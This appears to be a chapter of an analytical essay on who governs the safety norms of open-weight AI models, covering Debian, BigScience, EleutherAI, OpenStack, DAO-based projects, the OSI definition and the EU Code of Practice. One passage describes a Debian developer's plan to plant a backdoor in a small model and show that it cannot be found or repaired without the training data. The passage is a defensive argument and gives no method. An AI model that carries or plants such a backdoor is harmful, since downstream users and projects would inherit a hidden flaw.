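| Option | Preferred it to "none of the above" | Preferred "none of the above" | Head to head against option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
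| 1. Ban through the Social Contract | 144 | 257 | Lost 115–287 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | 267 | 139 | Lost 148–203 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | 176 | 230 | Lost 127–272 |
| 4. Accept for Debian-specific work | 259 | 146 | Lost 115–232 |
| 5. Responsible use | 281 | 126 | Won the vote |
| 6. A cautious approach | 276 | 133 | Lost 130–210 |
| 7. "Debian is created by humans" | 213 | 192 | Lost 139–251 |
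| 8. Avoid, on climate grounds | 225 | 176 | Lost 154–244 |

An option meets the quorum if the number of voters who prefer it to "none of the above" is at least one and a half times the square root of the number of developers. With 1,045 developers, the quorum was 49 voters, and all eight options easily met it. Each option must then beat "none of the above". Most need only a simple majority, but Debian's constitution requires three votes to one for a change to its founding documents, which include the Social Contract. Options 1 and 3 failed to meet this requirement, and option 1 would have failed even under a simple majority.

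Debian then compares the surviving options in pairs. For instance, 203 voters ranked option 5 above option 2, and 148 ranked them the other way round, so option 5 won that pair. Option 5 also beat every other surviving option, so it won the vote. If the majorities had formed a cycle, Debian would have applied a further rule to break it.

When Debian's developers voted on generative AI, six options that contradicted one another all beat "none of the above". One of them, option 7, would have barred the output of generative AI from direct contributions to Debian. If it had been the only proposal and people had voted the same way, it would have passed by 213 to 192. With rival options on the ballot, the developers instead chose a statement that neither endorses nor prohibits the tools. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that the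 result added no check on contributions beyond the human review Debian already relied on.

Whoever writes the options on a ballot has a good deal of power over the result. Debian limits that power by letting any developer with five sponsors add an option, but writing one takes time. A reform that Debian's members proposed in 2021 and later adopted treats all options equally and extends the discussion automatically if the ballot changes.

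Debian's members took years to build this system. The project began in 1993 and adopted its constitution in 1998. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro, 2007) found that members created formal authority but limited it with democratic checks, which let them try out different ideas of what their leaders should do. They eventually accepted broader authority than they had first designed. Their system depended on people staying long enough to learn from the earlier versions.

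### The vote on AI models that Debian did not hold

A year before the vote on AI-assisted contributions, Debian's developers came close to ruling on the models themselves. The "main" section of the archive from which people install Debian may hold only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines. Mo Zhou, a developer, wanted to settle whether a model meets them if its weights are permissively licensed but its training data is private or its training program is missing. Most permissively licensed open-weight models fit that description.

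His answer was no. The text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have kept such models out of main but left open whether they could go into the separate "non-free" section. It covered every kind of AI model, including those for vision and speech. Eight developers seconded it.

Zhou argued from safety as well as software freedom. In Debian's *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he questioned the common assumption that people can trust pre-trained models. He planned to use a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, to plant a backdoor in a small model. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker can trigger. He would then ask his colleagues to repair the model by editing its numbers, which is all they could do without the data and program that produced it. Other projects build on Debian, so they would inherit any such flaw. On this view, refusing to distribute a model that outsiders cannot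 rebuild is a safety norm.

He had asked for help with an early draft in February 2025 and formally proposed the resolution on 19 April. The objections that followed were mostly practical. One developer asked on Debian's mailing list how many models the project would have to remove from main, and nobody had an estimate. Others worried about the cost of hosting raw training data, although a supporter replied that Debian had helped get the Qt software library relicensed in 2000 and could achieve similar changes again. Someone else drafted a counter-proposal on the list, explaining that he had not realised the question was going to a vote.

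By 8 May Zhou had withdrawn the proposal. Days earlier he had told Debian's members that his own option was mature but the possible alternatives were not, and he now thought a vote without them would produce a less convincing result. He also wanted to search the archive first, and sketched a program that would scan every package and flag any file that might contain a model, so that a person could check it. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, withdrew a rival option that didn't have enough support anyway, to make an accidental vote less likely. He apologised to Zhou, whose months of work had stalled because everyone else was unprepared. Another developer, Russ Allbery, wrote that people "don't really engage until a GR [general resolution] is actually proposed".

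The count from 2026 suggests that Zhou was right to worry about a ballot with only one serious option. The developers also deserve credit for noticing how little they knew. But the episode weakens one of the best arguments for letting contributors decide, that they understand what they are voting on. Debian's developers are experts in assembling software, but many had not thought through what a trained model is or which packages contained one. They weren't ready to decide, even with an unusually good voting system and a carefully prepared proposal.

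### BigScience

BigScience is the most ambitious attempt to build a large language model as a volunteer project. It produced BLOOM, a multilingual open-weight model, and a training dataset called ROOTS. Linåker and colleagues report that the project involved more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations and 66 countries. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government subsidised time on the Jean Zay supercomputer.

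The organisers began with 200 to 300 personal invitations and then opened the project to anyone, which attracted around 1,000 people. One organiser described looking beyond their own network for people from missing regions, such as South America. The project also welcomed people with non-technical skills. Volunteers joined working groups on subjects such as data, modelling and organisation, and coordinated across time zones on Hugging Face's Slack channels.

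BigScience also paid more attention to safety norms than most model projects. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes an ethical charter that participants designed together, and reports that the model's licence contains 13 restrictions on use, based on the charter and on the limitations set out in the model's documentation. Users therefore had to accept terms that could be traced back to values volunteers had discussed. But the restrictions weakened BLOOM's claim to be open source. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, doesn't count BLOOM as fully open, though it thinks the model would probably qualify with some changes to its legal terms.

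Volunteers clearly shaped BigScience's charter, and probably much else, but Hugging Face's chief scientific officer held final authority over decisions. If the volunteers had disagreed with the company about whether to release BLOOM, the company would have decided. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and most of its employees took part in the project, which had between 12 and 45 people working on it full-time. Linåker and colleagues' review of earlier research lists BigScience as an example of informal, decentralised governance, but their own interviews suggest it was closer to a large consultation with a company at the centre.

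An interviewee from EleutherAI, another open-model group, thought BigScience had suffered from sharing decisions among too many people. The project was "done by committee" and took a lot of work and time, which did not seem to the interviewee a great way to run research. The interviewee complained that a group trying to direct dozens of people ends up looking for a compromise instead of agreement.

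This is one person's impression, but it is plausible. Training a large model involves many technical choices that affect one another, and a compromise between two good designs can be worse than either. The argument is weaker for safety norms. A committee that takes three months to agree on forbidden uses may delay the project very little, since the engineers can keep working in the meantime. And where people disagree because their interests differ, as they do about imitation, a compromise may be the best result available.

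### EleutherAI, Aya and Bielik

EleutherAI's core team controls its two main software libraries, GPT-NeoX for training models and the LM Evaluation Harness for testing them. The interviewee said that they value community input but that "we are the decision makers", because dozens of teams rely on GPT-NeoX and thousands on the Harness, and a careless change could break their work. Outside these libraries, volunteers organise their own projects on EleutherAI's Discord server. When someone suggests an idea that the staff have no time for, the staff may ask that person to lead it.

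Volunteers at EleutherAI can win real authority, but mainly over new projects that few people depend on yet. The core team is more cautious with projects that many people rely on. That is good engineering, but if EleutherAI treated safety norms the same way, volunteers would have the least power over the rules that affect the most people.

The multilingual Aya project gave its contributors a different kind of influence, letting them decide how much to do and whether to take on leadership roles. It aimed to cover 101 languages, and its organisers often held the same meeting four times for different time zones. An organiser said that speakers of languages with little digital text were especially keen, because they had seen models leave their languages out. These skilled contributors had also been affected by earlier developers' choices, and the examples they wrote and collected could change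 what the next model learned.

SpeakLeash, the foundation behind the Polish Bielik models, has about 3,500 passive members on Discord and 100 active ones. Its community has answered surveys about toxic language and built tools for collecting data, checking its quality and recording which answers people prefer. Those preferences can influence what a model refuses if the founders decide to train on them.

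Linåker and colleagues were struck that, apart from copyright and data licensing, responsible AI practices and safety considerations were "largely absent" from their interview findings. The interviews were about collaboration in general, so this doesn't show that the projects ignored safety. But the researchers also asked how the projects governed themselves, and if contributors regularly debated model refusals or dangerous abilities, somebody would probably have mentioned it.

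### Do models keep their communities?

Debian took five years to adopt its constitution. But an open-weight model rarely holds people's attention for even a few months, according to a study Choksi and colleagues presented at the 2025 FAccT conference. They collected public data on 1,122,334 Hugging Face models from May 2022 to December 2024, and only 94,997 of the models (8.5%) had any comments, discussion threads or proposed changes.

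On average, activity around a model lasted about 43 days and involved two people. Among models with at least 100 days of activity, weekly numbers of comments and contributors peaked early, fell sharply, and settled at a low level about 50 days after the first comment.

An average over so many models could hide a few healthy communities, so the researchers also examined models with at least ten contributors. They measured the trend in activity with Kendall's tau, a statistic based on whether activity was higher or lower in the later week of every possible pair. It runs from 1, if activity always rose, to −1, if it always fell. Models with more than 100 contributors consistently scored below −0.3, which means that, ignoring ties, activity was lower in the later week for more than 65% of the pairs. Bigger communities tended to shrink faster, the opposite of what usually happens in open-source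 software.

People were still interested in open models, however. Comments across the platform rose by 769% between the first three months of the data and the last three. Users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its chips, gathered around each new release and then left it, a pattern Choksi and colleagues call nomadic.

They also read the discussions around the most persistently active models. Many comments were requests for help. For Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, one Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments. Two threads about one of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 35 and 53 replies, were full of people who couldn't get access to it. Geneformer, a model for genetics research, was a partial exception, because outsiders proposed substantial technical changes and the maintainer answered their questions about data and code. Its makers had published more of what people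 need to reproduce the model, so outsiders had more to work with.

Contributors would struggle to govern a model through its Hugging Face page, because most of them would have left by the time they agreed on who could vote. These early departures also take away one of their usual ways of putting pressure on a project's leaders. In software, dissatisfied contributors can fork a project, copying it and developing it under their own rules, as much of the OpenOffice community did when it moved to LibreOffice. The threat is serious only if other people might follow. Choksi and colleagues argue that forking a model puts little pressure on its leaders, because the community will soon abandon the original anyway.

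Their data misses discussion on Discord and Reddit, where many model communities meet, and the researchers acknowledge that EleutherAI's is one of them. Comments are also a poor measure of whether people could make decisions together if asked. The study is much stronger evidence against self-government for individual models than against it for organisations that make several. EleutherAI and SpeakLeash have both outlasted particular models, and a group like that could keep a voter list and a set of rules from one release to the next.

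### How good is the case for contributors?

Contributors have useful knowledge, but only of narrow subjects. A Polish speaker who has rated thousands of sentences for toxicity knows things about Polish insults that an engineer in California does not. That qualifies her to help decide what a Polish model should refuse to write, but not to judge whether the same model could help someone attack a computer network. Debian's aborted resolution shows how quickly even very capable contributors can face questions they don't know enough to answer.

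The most committed contributors are often those paid to contribute, which weakens commitment as an argument for letting contributors decide. An interviewee from Masakhane, a grassroots project for African languages, said that it decided to hire a community manager because volunteers kept leaving when their jobs or lives changed. If votes go to those who stay and do the most, paid staff will get many of them. Suppose 1,000 volunteers each give a project two hours a week, for a total of 2,000 hours. A sponsor's 45 full-time employees would give 1,800 hours, and each would look about 20 times as dedicated as a volunteer.

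Apache treats contributors as individuals. In *How the Apache Software Foundation selects open source projects*, a board member writes that Apache's affiliations are with people, not companies, and that nobody can buy a seat on the board. Companies therefore can't vote in their own name, but an employee may still consider what her manager would think. The veto helps more, since one independent committee member can block a change that ten employees of the same firm want. But it doesn't apply to releases, where a sponsor's commercial interests are likely to be strongest.

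The argument that the work belongs to those who did it is most convincing when a rule is mostly about the work. Debian's 2026 vote concerned how its contributors write and review each other's code, and they will bear most of the consequences. Turnout was also reasonable, as at least 409 contributors ranked the options, about 39% of those eligible.

Safety norms usually protect people other than the contributors who vote on them, so the small size of these electorates matters more here. Defenders can reply that contributors do think about other people. The eighth option on Debian's ballot asked developers to avoid language models because of the damage to the climate, which affects everybody, and more developers preferred it to "none of the above" than the reverse. But it lost by 154 to 244 to the winning option, which left contributors free to use the tools. The developers may have been right,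 but people outside the project had no vote.

Projects can recruit the people a model affects, as Aya did with speakers of neglected languages. This works well where those people want the model to exist and have something to add to it. It is much less likely to work for people whom the model could imitate or defraud. They don't yet know that it will harm them, and months of labeling data is a lot to ask of them before they get a say. Recruitment also gives newcomers only the powers that contributors already have, which in Aya did not include making the final decision.

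### Which decisions have contributors controlled?

Contributors have had more influence over the training data than over any of the other five decisions about an open-weight model. BigScience's volunteers had a working group on data, and contributors to Aya and Bielik helped produce or collect the data for those projects. Contributors have influenced refusals less directly. Bielik's volunteers supplied judgements about toxic language, and the founders then decided how to train the model.

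Volunteers had no binding vote on whether to release the weights in any of these cases. BigScience's participants helped decide what BLOOM's licence forbids, through the charter, but Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had final authority. A separate question is whether those restrictions carried over to models that other people made from BLOOM.

Among contributors, Debian's developers have the clearest right to decide, even though they didn't build a model. They can determine by binding vote which models their archive will carry, much as a hosting platform decides what to host. In 2025 they could have voted to shut most open-weight models out of the archive's main section, but they postponed the decision. Contributors also control deployment in products they run themselves, but so does anyone else who downloads the weights.

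## What happens when users decide?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change how their own copy behaves, so users already settle many questions themselves. Giving them a say over a model that other people also use is harder. They could elect representatives, write rules for their own group, or switch to another model in the hope that the developer notices.

### Three groups called users

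"User" can mean a person who downloads the weights, a deployer, or an end user of the deployer's product. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a model to write horror stories, and a company builds the same model into a homework helper for schools. The hobbyist wants vivid violence, but the company wants the model to refuse to write it because parents would complain. A pupil might want to ask the homework helper about her drinking without anyone finding out, while her school would want an alert.

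These users also have very unequal power. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that weights are "inert" until somebody with capital, computing power and engineers uses them, which few people can do with the largest models, though they accept that people can run smaller models on their own computers. If everyone who downloaded the model had one vote, the hobbyist would have as many votes as the homework company, and the company's 100,000 pupils would have none.

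### OpenStack's User Committee

OpenStack is free software that organisations use to run their own cloud-computing services. When the project set up its governance in 2012, it gave developers a Technical Committee and users a separate User Committee. The User Committee was meant mainly for operators, the engineers who ran OpenStack at their companies, but also for people who wrote programs that relied on it.

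To vote for the User Committee, a person had to belong to OpenStack's foundation and count as an "Active User Contributor". Under the committee's charter, people could earn that status by organising user groups, moderating operators' meetings, taking part in working groups or writing for the project's magazine. OpenStack checked some of this activity using chat logs and other online records, and the rest by hand. In a 2017 election for two seats, OpenStack counted only activity in the previous six months.

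Under these rules, OpenStack had a list of real people who could vote, but most users weren't on it. An engineer who ran OpenStack every day but never volunteered had no vote, and neither did the customers of a company whose website depended on it. Only users who had done some work for the project could vote, so the electorate was closer to Apache's than its name suggests.

The five members of OpenStack's user committee served one-year terms. They had to discuss a motion in public for at least four business days, and it passed if more of them voted for it than against. They could approve working groups, track how people used OpenStack, and speak for users before the board and the Technical Committee. Their charter did not let them change the software or block a release.

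By early 2020, hardly anyone wanted to serve on OpenStack's User Committee. A meeting log (OpenStack, 2020) shows the committee looking for three candidates. One member had heard from only one person and wasn't sure he was serious, and in the end nobody stood. Later that month, in *Uniting the TC and the UC* (OpenStack, 2020), Thierry Carrez proposed merging it with the Technical Committee. He argued that having separate bodies kept up "the illusion that devs and ops are different breeds" and sometimes discouraged operators from running for the Technical Committee.

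One participant suspected that fewer people voted as users than as developers, and worried that a joint election would reduce users' representation. Carrez replied that people with operating experience already held 10 of the Technical Committee's 13 seats, and that finding volunteers had become harder than getting elected. Elsakhawy (2020), writing for the User Committee, accepted the merger but wanted the new body to keep representing users and supporting their local groups.

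Carrez (2020) announced in *Status update* that OpenStack's Technical Committee and User Committee would act as one from 1 August, and that user voters would be able to vote in Technical Committee elections. Amending the bylaws would have been costly, so OpenStack formally kept the User Committee, made up of five Technical Committee members with an honorary chair.

Users arguably gained by giving up a committee with little power in return for votes for the one that governed the software. But this worked because operators were skilled engineers whose employers depended on OpenStack for years, and many of them had started to help develop it. Pupils using a homework helper are unlikely to do the same. The hobbyist could, but the communities that Choksi and colleagues found around models on Hugging Face would barely last long enough to hold an election.

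### A constitution for each community

An elected committee has to settle on one set of rules for everybody, whereas the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a method that lets each group write its own. The organisation, which focuses on public participation in AI, had earlier worked with Anthropic to fine-tune a version of Claude to follow principles from a sample of the American public.

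In Community Models, members of a group propose principles for the AI and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, an online polling tool. Software sorts the members into opinion groups by how they voted. A principle enters the group's constitution only if it has high support in every opinion group.

Suppose a community of 100 people splits into opinion groups of 70 and 30, and a principle needs "high support", meaning at least 60%, in each group. One principle wins 65 votes in the larger group and 6 in the smaller. It has 71% support overall but fails because only 20% of the smaller group supports it. Another wins 50 votes in the larger group and 22 in the smaller. Its overall support is almost the same, at 72%, but it passes because more than 70% of each group is in favour. This rule protects a minority that votes together, but does much less for one whose members are scattered across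 the opinion groups.

The constitution then guides the model's answers without fine-tuning. The model compares the question with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles, and revises it before the user sees it. A group can have its own rules without paying to train a model. But the weights stay the same, so anyone who runs the model without the constitution gets its original behaviour.

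The organisation reports on three trials in particular. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English and took account of local data-protection law. Nigerian digital influencers wanted one that would warn them about ethical red lines and respect the country's varied religious and cultural norms. Second Life Project supports people returning to society after long prison sentences. Its members wanted a safe place to ask questions, because therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents. Under their constitution, the model was always to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer.

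All three groups finished their constitutions and got a working model, but many participants then hardly used it. The organisation says this is because most people use chatbots alone and can get what they want by changing their own instructions. It also found that people start with abstract values such as fairness and struggle to say how an AI should act on them. The voting rule may make this worse, because a vague principle is less likely than a precise one to lose any opinion group's support.

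The Collective Intelligence Project now thinks the method would better suit institutions, such as a school district that introduces AI tutors for thousands of pupils. This is convincing, because a pupil can't rewrite the district's instructions. But somebody would have to decide whether the "community" is the pupils, their parents, the teachers or all of them, and the district would have to agree to follow the result. None of the three trials tested either of these.

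### Rules that deployers write

OpenAI has made it easier for deployers to enforce their own rules. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that classify whether text breaks a written policy. The deployer supplies the policy and the text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The deployer then decides whether and how to act on it.

Most earlier filters learned from thousands of examples that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They were not given the policy, so changing it meant retraining them. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a deployer can edit the written policy instead. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could flag posts about cheating, and a review site could flag reviews that look fake.

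OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria, and borderline examples. A deployer worried about imitation could define a "named living person", forbid messages written in such a person's name, allow clearly labelled parody, and add a few examples of each. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, about a page. A deployer can combine several policies, but OpenAI found that each addition makes the model slightly less accurate.

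OpenAI admits that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which may also be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. Deployers can also use the model to enforce bad rules. The homework company could write a policy that flags every mention of alcohol without giving the pupil any say. OpenAI tested the model with specialists from Discord, SafetyKit, Tomoro and ROOST, which builds open safety tools. These specialists could represent deployers well, but were less able to represent end users.

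Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee made a related criticism in Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025). They welcomed the release of the open tool but pointed out that the policies and examples behind OpenAI's own safety systems aren't open. People can use the tool to write their own rules, but they can't see the rules OpenAI applies to them. OpenAI has published policies on risks to teenagers, such as dangerous challenges and violent roleplay, but these are recommendations to other developers and don't necessarily cover everything OpenAI does itself.

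### Leaving instead of voting

Users who dislike a model's rules can also choose another model, or fork the one they have. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and contrasted it with "voice", which includes complaints and campaigns as well as votes. Exit puts pressure on an organisation without anyone organising a vote. But it shows only that people are unhappy, not why, and it can weaken voice if the people who care most leave first.

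In the hypothetical vote on whether to remove a model's ability to imitate people, 12,000 of the project's 40,000 users wanted it removed. If all 12,000 left in protest, support for removal would fall from 30% to zero, and the developer would hear no objections from the remaining users.

Hirschman wrote mostly about customers and members whose departure hurts the organisation they leave. A developer that gives its weights away may lose no money when a hobbyist stops using them. It has more reason to worry about losing large hosts, at least where its licence makes them pay, as Moonshot's can. Exit therefore gives companies that bring the developer revenue much more influence than people who don't.

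Downloads are also a poor substitute for votes. Most users choose the same few models, even though the 1% of Hugging Face models that account for 99% of downloads number in the thousands. Someone who moves to an obscure derivative with better rules hardly changes the totals. People also choose a model for its size, speed, language and licence, and a download count doesn't show how much its safety norms mattered. Users constantly move to new releases, which makes it even harder to tell whether they left a model in protest.

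Exit works quite well for people who want fewer safeguards. Thousands of "uncensored" variants are available, and someone who downloads one gets what she wants even if nobody else downloads it. But exit works badly for people who want more protection from what others do with a model. A teacher who stops using the invented project's model is no safer from forged messages, because the forger still has his copy.

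End users such as the pupil often can't leave. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends that AI companies work towards giving their users and workers a significant formal voice. But a pupil might benefit more from a voice at the school or the company that sells the homework helper than from one at the model's developer.

### Who gets to vote, and how many times?

A developer that wanted users to vote would first have to find them, but it doesn't know who has its model. It can't count users by downloads either, because one engineer may download the same model to ten servers, while a company may download it once and serve a million people.

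The developer could let anyone register, but then one person could open many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. An attacker needs far fewer fake accounts when turnout is low. If all 40,000 users in the invented project voted, 28,000 to 12,000, to keep imitation, someone would need 16,001 fake accounts to reverse the result. If only 2% voted and split in the same proportions, 560 to 240, 321 fake accounts would be enough.

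Checking identities would help stop people from voting more than once, but many people download open models because they don't want a company to know what they are doing. Encointer, a project in Zurich, instead has people attend in-person meetings held at the same time, so that nobody can attend more than one. That might suit a town, but attending a meeting is a lot of effort just to vote on a chatbot.

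Cryptocurrency projects have tried another solution: counting money instead of people. Many of them run as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote using a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Fortune (2026) compares most DAOs to public companies, because a member's influence depends on how many of the project's cryptocurrency tokens she owns. Creating fake accounts gains her no extra votes, since 1,000 tokens carry 1,000 votes whether one account holds them or 50 do.

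The obvious drawback of token voting is that rich people get more votes. *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, 2025) warns that the interests of the largest holders may differ from those of smaller holders, who are often the users. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can buy votes and that low participation lets a minority take control. Token voting does give more power to people with a larger financial stake, but that isn't the kind of stake Brighouse and Fleurbaey meant. A teacher who might lose her job over a forged message has a lot at stake, for example, but may own no tokens.

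Some DAOs use quadratic voting, which gives each person votes equal to the square root of her tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes instead of 10,000. But if she divides her tokens equally among 100 accounts, each account has 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. Quadratic voting therefore limits the power of wealth only if the project can identify who is behind each account, and token voting was supposed to avoid the need to do that.

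### Dobby's owners

Sentient, an organisation that combines AI with cryptocurrency, makes the boldest claim that users control an open-weight model. The Sentient Foundation calls its AI "community-owned" and "community-controlled". One of its models, Dobby, is a blunt-spoken version of Meta's Llama 3.3. Fireworks AI's *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B* states that about 700,000 people own and control the model, and that it works only in line with "pro-freedom and pro-crypto values".

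These owners hold NFTs, which are digital certificates recorded on a blockchain. According to a Sentient press release carried by DL News, more than 650,000 people took part in the campaign to claim one. They had to prove that they were human and pass a randomised IQ test. Requiring proof that they were human makes sense as a defence against fake accounts, but an IQ test is an odd way to choose a model's owners and has the same weakness as Mill's extra votes for educated people.

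There is no sign that Dobby's owners have ever held a binding vote on how it behaves. Sentient invited feedback on early versions, which is consultation, not a binding vote. In January 2026 the foundation was still in charge, with token-based governance planned for later, according to the *Sentient Project In‑Depth Research Report* (2026). That source isn't particularly strong, but in August Allen and colleagues similarly found that people across the field had explored community governance of AI models' values but not put it into practice. When blockchain projects for AI hold votes, they are usually about rewards or a network's technical settings.

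Even a binding vote would be hard to enforce. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025), a paper connected with Sentient, describes the problem of making a model openly available while a community still owns and governs it. A blockchain can automatically move money after a vote, but it can't retrain a model. Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could put down a deposit, which they would lose if they failed to prove they had trained the model as the voters wanted. Methods for proving this are still far from ready for the most advanced models. Dobby's owners also couldn't stop anyone from fine-tuning a downloaded copy.

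### Would users vote for weaker safeguards?

The most serious objection to letting users decide is that they get the benefits of a permissive model while other people suffer much of the harm. Suppose the 40,000 users and 1,000,000 outsiders in the invented example are all equally likely to be victims of imitation. Users would then suffer about 4% of the harm and receive all the benefit. If they cared only about themselves, they would keep the ability unless it did more than about 26 times as much harm as good.

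Real users aren't that selfish, and some have reasons to want safeguards. Deployers can lose customers or face lawsuits if their products cause harm, and a filter like gpt-oss-safeguard would have little purpose if all deployers wanted fewer restrictions. The Nigerian influencers asked for a model that would respect other people's religious norms and warn them when they were about to cross an ethical line. But they had volunteered to write a constitution, so they were probably more conscientious than the average user. The popularity of uncensored variants suggests that other users don't want safeguards, although people may download them for harmless reasons, such as writing crime fiction.

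Defenders of user control reply that users know best where safeguards fail or get in the way. Pistilli argues in Hugging Face's *Preserving Agency* (2025) that when experts identify the risks and engineers build the protections, the result can be too restrictive or out of step with what users need. The best example is Second Life Project, where people who had been in prison knew that speaking to a parole officer could put them at risk. A panel of experts might well have approved that advice because it sounds responsible.

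This shows that developers should listen to users, but doesn't by itself show that users should make the final decision. The better argument for letting Second Life Project decide is that its members would suffer most from bad advice and the rule does little harm to others. The rule also applies only to their own copy of the model, so nobody else has to accept it. If members wanted the model to help them hide parole violations, they would know the system just as well, but the people whom parole conditions protect would have a strong reason to object.

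## What happens when organised stakeholders decide?

Second Life Project wrote its rules without the people parole conditions protect. A multi-stakeholder body would bring both groups together with the company that made the model and perhaps a government official. Members of such bodies usually come from companies, research institutions, governments and civil society, which includes charities, unions and campaign groups. Ideally, they agree on rules they can all accept.

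### Seats, voices and drafts

Some of these bodies give every member organisation one vote, while others divide the votes between groups. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certified timber, has chambers for environmental, social and economic interests, each with a third of the votes however many members it has. If the invented project gave contributors, users and outsiders a chamber each, it would in effect average the three groups' percentages. Removing imitation narrowly passed under that rule.

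Other bodies decide by consensus, which usually means that nobody maintains a serious objection, even if some members disagree. Consensus protects small groups, but it also lets each of them hold out for concessions, and if the talks fail, the existing rule stays. The chair normally has to judge which objections are serious.

In many bodies, participants can comment on a draft but not vote on it, and a chair or board decides what to change. This gives whoever writes the draft a great deal of influence. If 500 organisations send in conflicting comments, the drafter can find some support for almost any revision.

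### Defining open source AI

The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source software BLOOM's licence did not meet, spent more than two years defining the term for AI. Version 1.0 of the AI definition, published on 28 October 2024, requires that people be able to use an open source AI system for any purpose without asking permission. The definition was meant to address openness rather than safety, but it affects safety norms because a developer that forbids weapons-making in its licence can't call its model open source under it.

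Anyone could comment on the Initiative's public forum. The Initiative also held workshops on several continents, helped by a grant of about $250,000 from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. In early 2024 it recruited roughly 30 volunteers into four working groups, each of which examined one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, EleutherAI's Pythia or OpenCV, a software library for analysing images. Meta employees sat in the Llama 2 group and EleutherAI staff in the Pythia group. These members knew the systems well, but Meta was also helping to write a standard that its own model might fail.

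The volunteers voted on which components a person would need to use, study, modify and share each system. The Initiative's facilitators totalled the votes for each component and used the totals to prepare a draft. Training data was the most contested component, and critics on the forum argued that the count understated support for requiring it.

Combining votes in this way can mislead even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose ten people vote on three components.

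| Component | Needed to use | Needed to study | Needed to modify | Needed to share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Code that runs the model | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 32 |
| Training data | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |

Training data scores well below the average total of 30. But nine of the ten voters think nobody can properly study or modify the system without it. It scores badly only because people don't need it to run the model or pass on a copy. If an open source system must allow all four activities, a component that is essential to any one of them should be required.

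The final definition requires the weights, the code and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. The Initiative treated the working groups' votes as advice for its drafters rather than as a binding decision. It argued that requiring the data would exclude models trained on material that developers can't lawfully publish, such as medical records.

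That is a good argument for the outcome, but it doesn't address the complaint about the count. An organisation can reasonably ask 30 volunteers for advice and then depart from it. It is harder to justify then presenting the result as the community's own, as the Initiative did when it called the process "co-design".

Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, thought the definition was so lax that it eroded the meaning of open source. Meta, whose Llama 2 had failed the Initiative's test, rejected the definition too. Neither could block it, because the Initiative's board had the final say.

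### The election that followed

In early 2025 the Red Hat lawyer Richard Fontana, the Debian developer Luke Faraone and Kuhn, all critics of the Initiative, sought seats on its board with a shared platform that included repealing the AI definition. The Initiative's individual members and affiliated organisations were to vote in March.

Faraone did not get on the ballot. The Initiative had announced a closing date for nominations without making the time zone clear, and Faraone applied on the evening of that date, Pacific time. The Initiative said the deadline was in Coordinated Universal Time, in which it was already the next day.

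Kuhn and Fontana both stood for the board. After voting closed, the Initiative asked candidates to sign its agreement for directors, which included a promise to support the board's decisions in public. Both men removed terms they objected to before signing. The Initiative rejected the amended agreements, excluded both men from the count, and announced the winners without revealing how many votes either man had received.

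Many boards expect directors to present a united front, so the clause wasn't unusual. But these candidates were standing to reverse one of the board's decisions, and members had already voted when the Initiative used the clause to exclude them. If the Initiative had required signatures before the vote, members could at least have chosen among candidates who were able to serve.

The elections were formally advisory, since the board appointed directors after seeing how members had voted. In early 2026 the Initiative called off that spring's election, acknowledged that members had found the arrangement confusing, and asked a working group to recommend a better way to choose directors. Members who disliked the AI definition had therefore taken part in two non-binding votes, one on the definition's components and one on the board.

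### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's drafters were clearer about who would decide. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, and requires developers of the most advanced ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice when the European Commission opened it on 30 September 2024. They included model developers, companies that build on models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. The Commission divided them into four working groups under 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The chairs wrote and published three drafts, invited comments on each,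 and released the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline.

The participants had no vote, but the Commission invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave large technology companies privileged access. Other participants were often confined to big online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they most wanted answered. The Commission replied that developers would be the ones following the code. It had announced the workshops at the start and promised every participant a summary.

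The Commission was partly right, because a chair who wants to require a safety test should ask the people who would run it whether it works and how long it takes. But developers shouldn't get to argue privately about which harms matter, since they have no special insight into that. Other participants who rely on a summary also learn what a company claimed only after the conversation is over.

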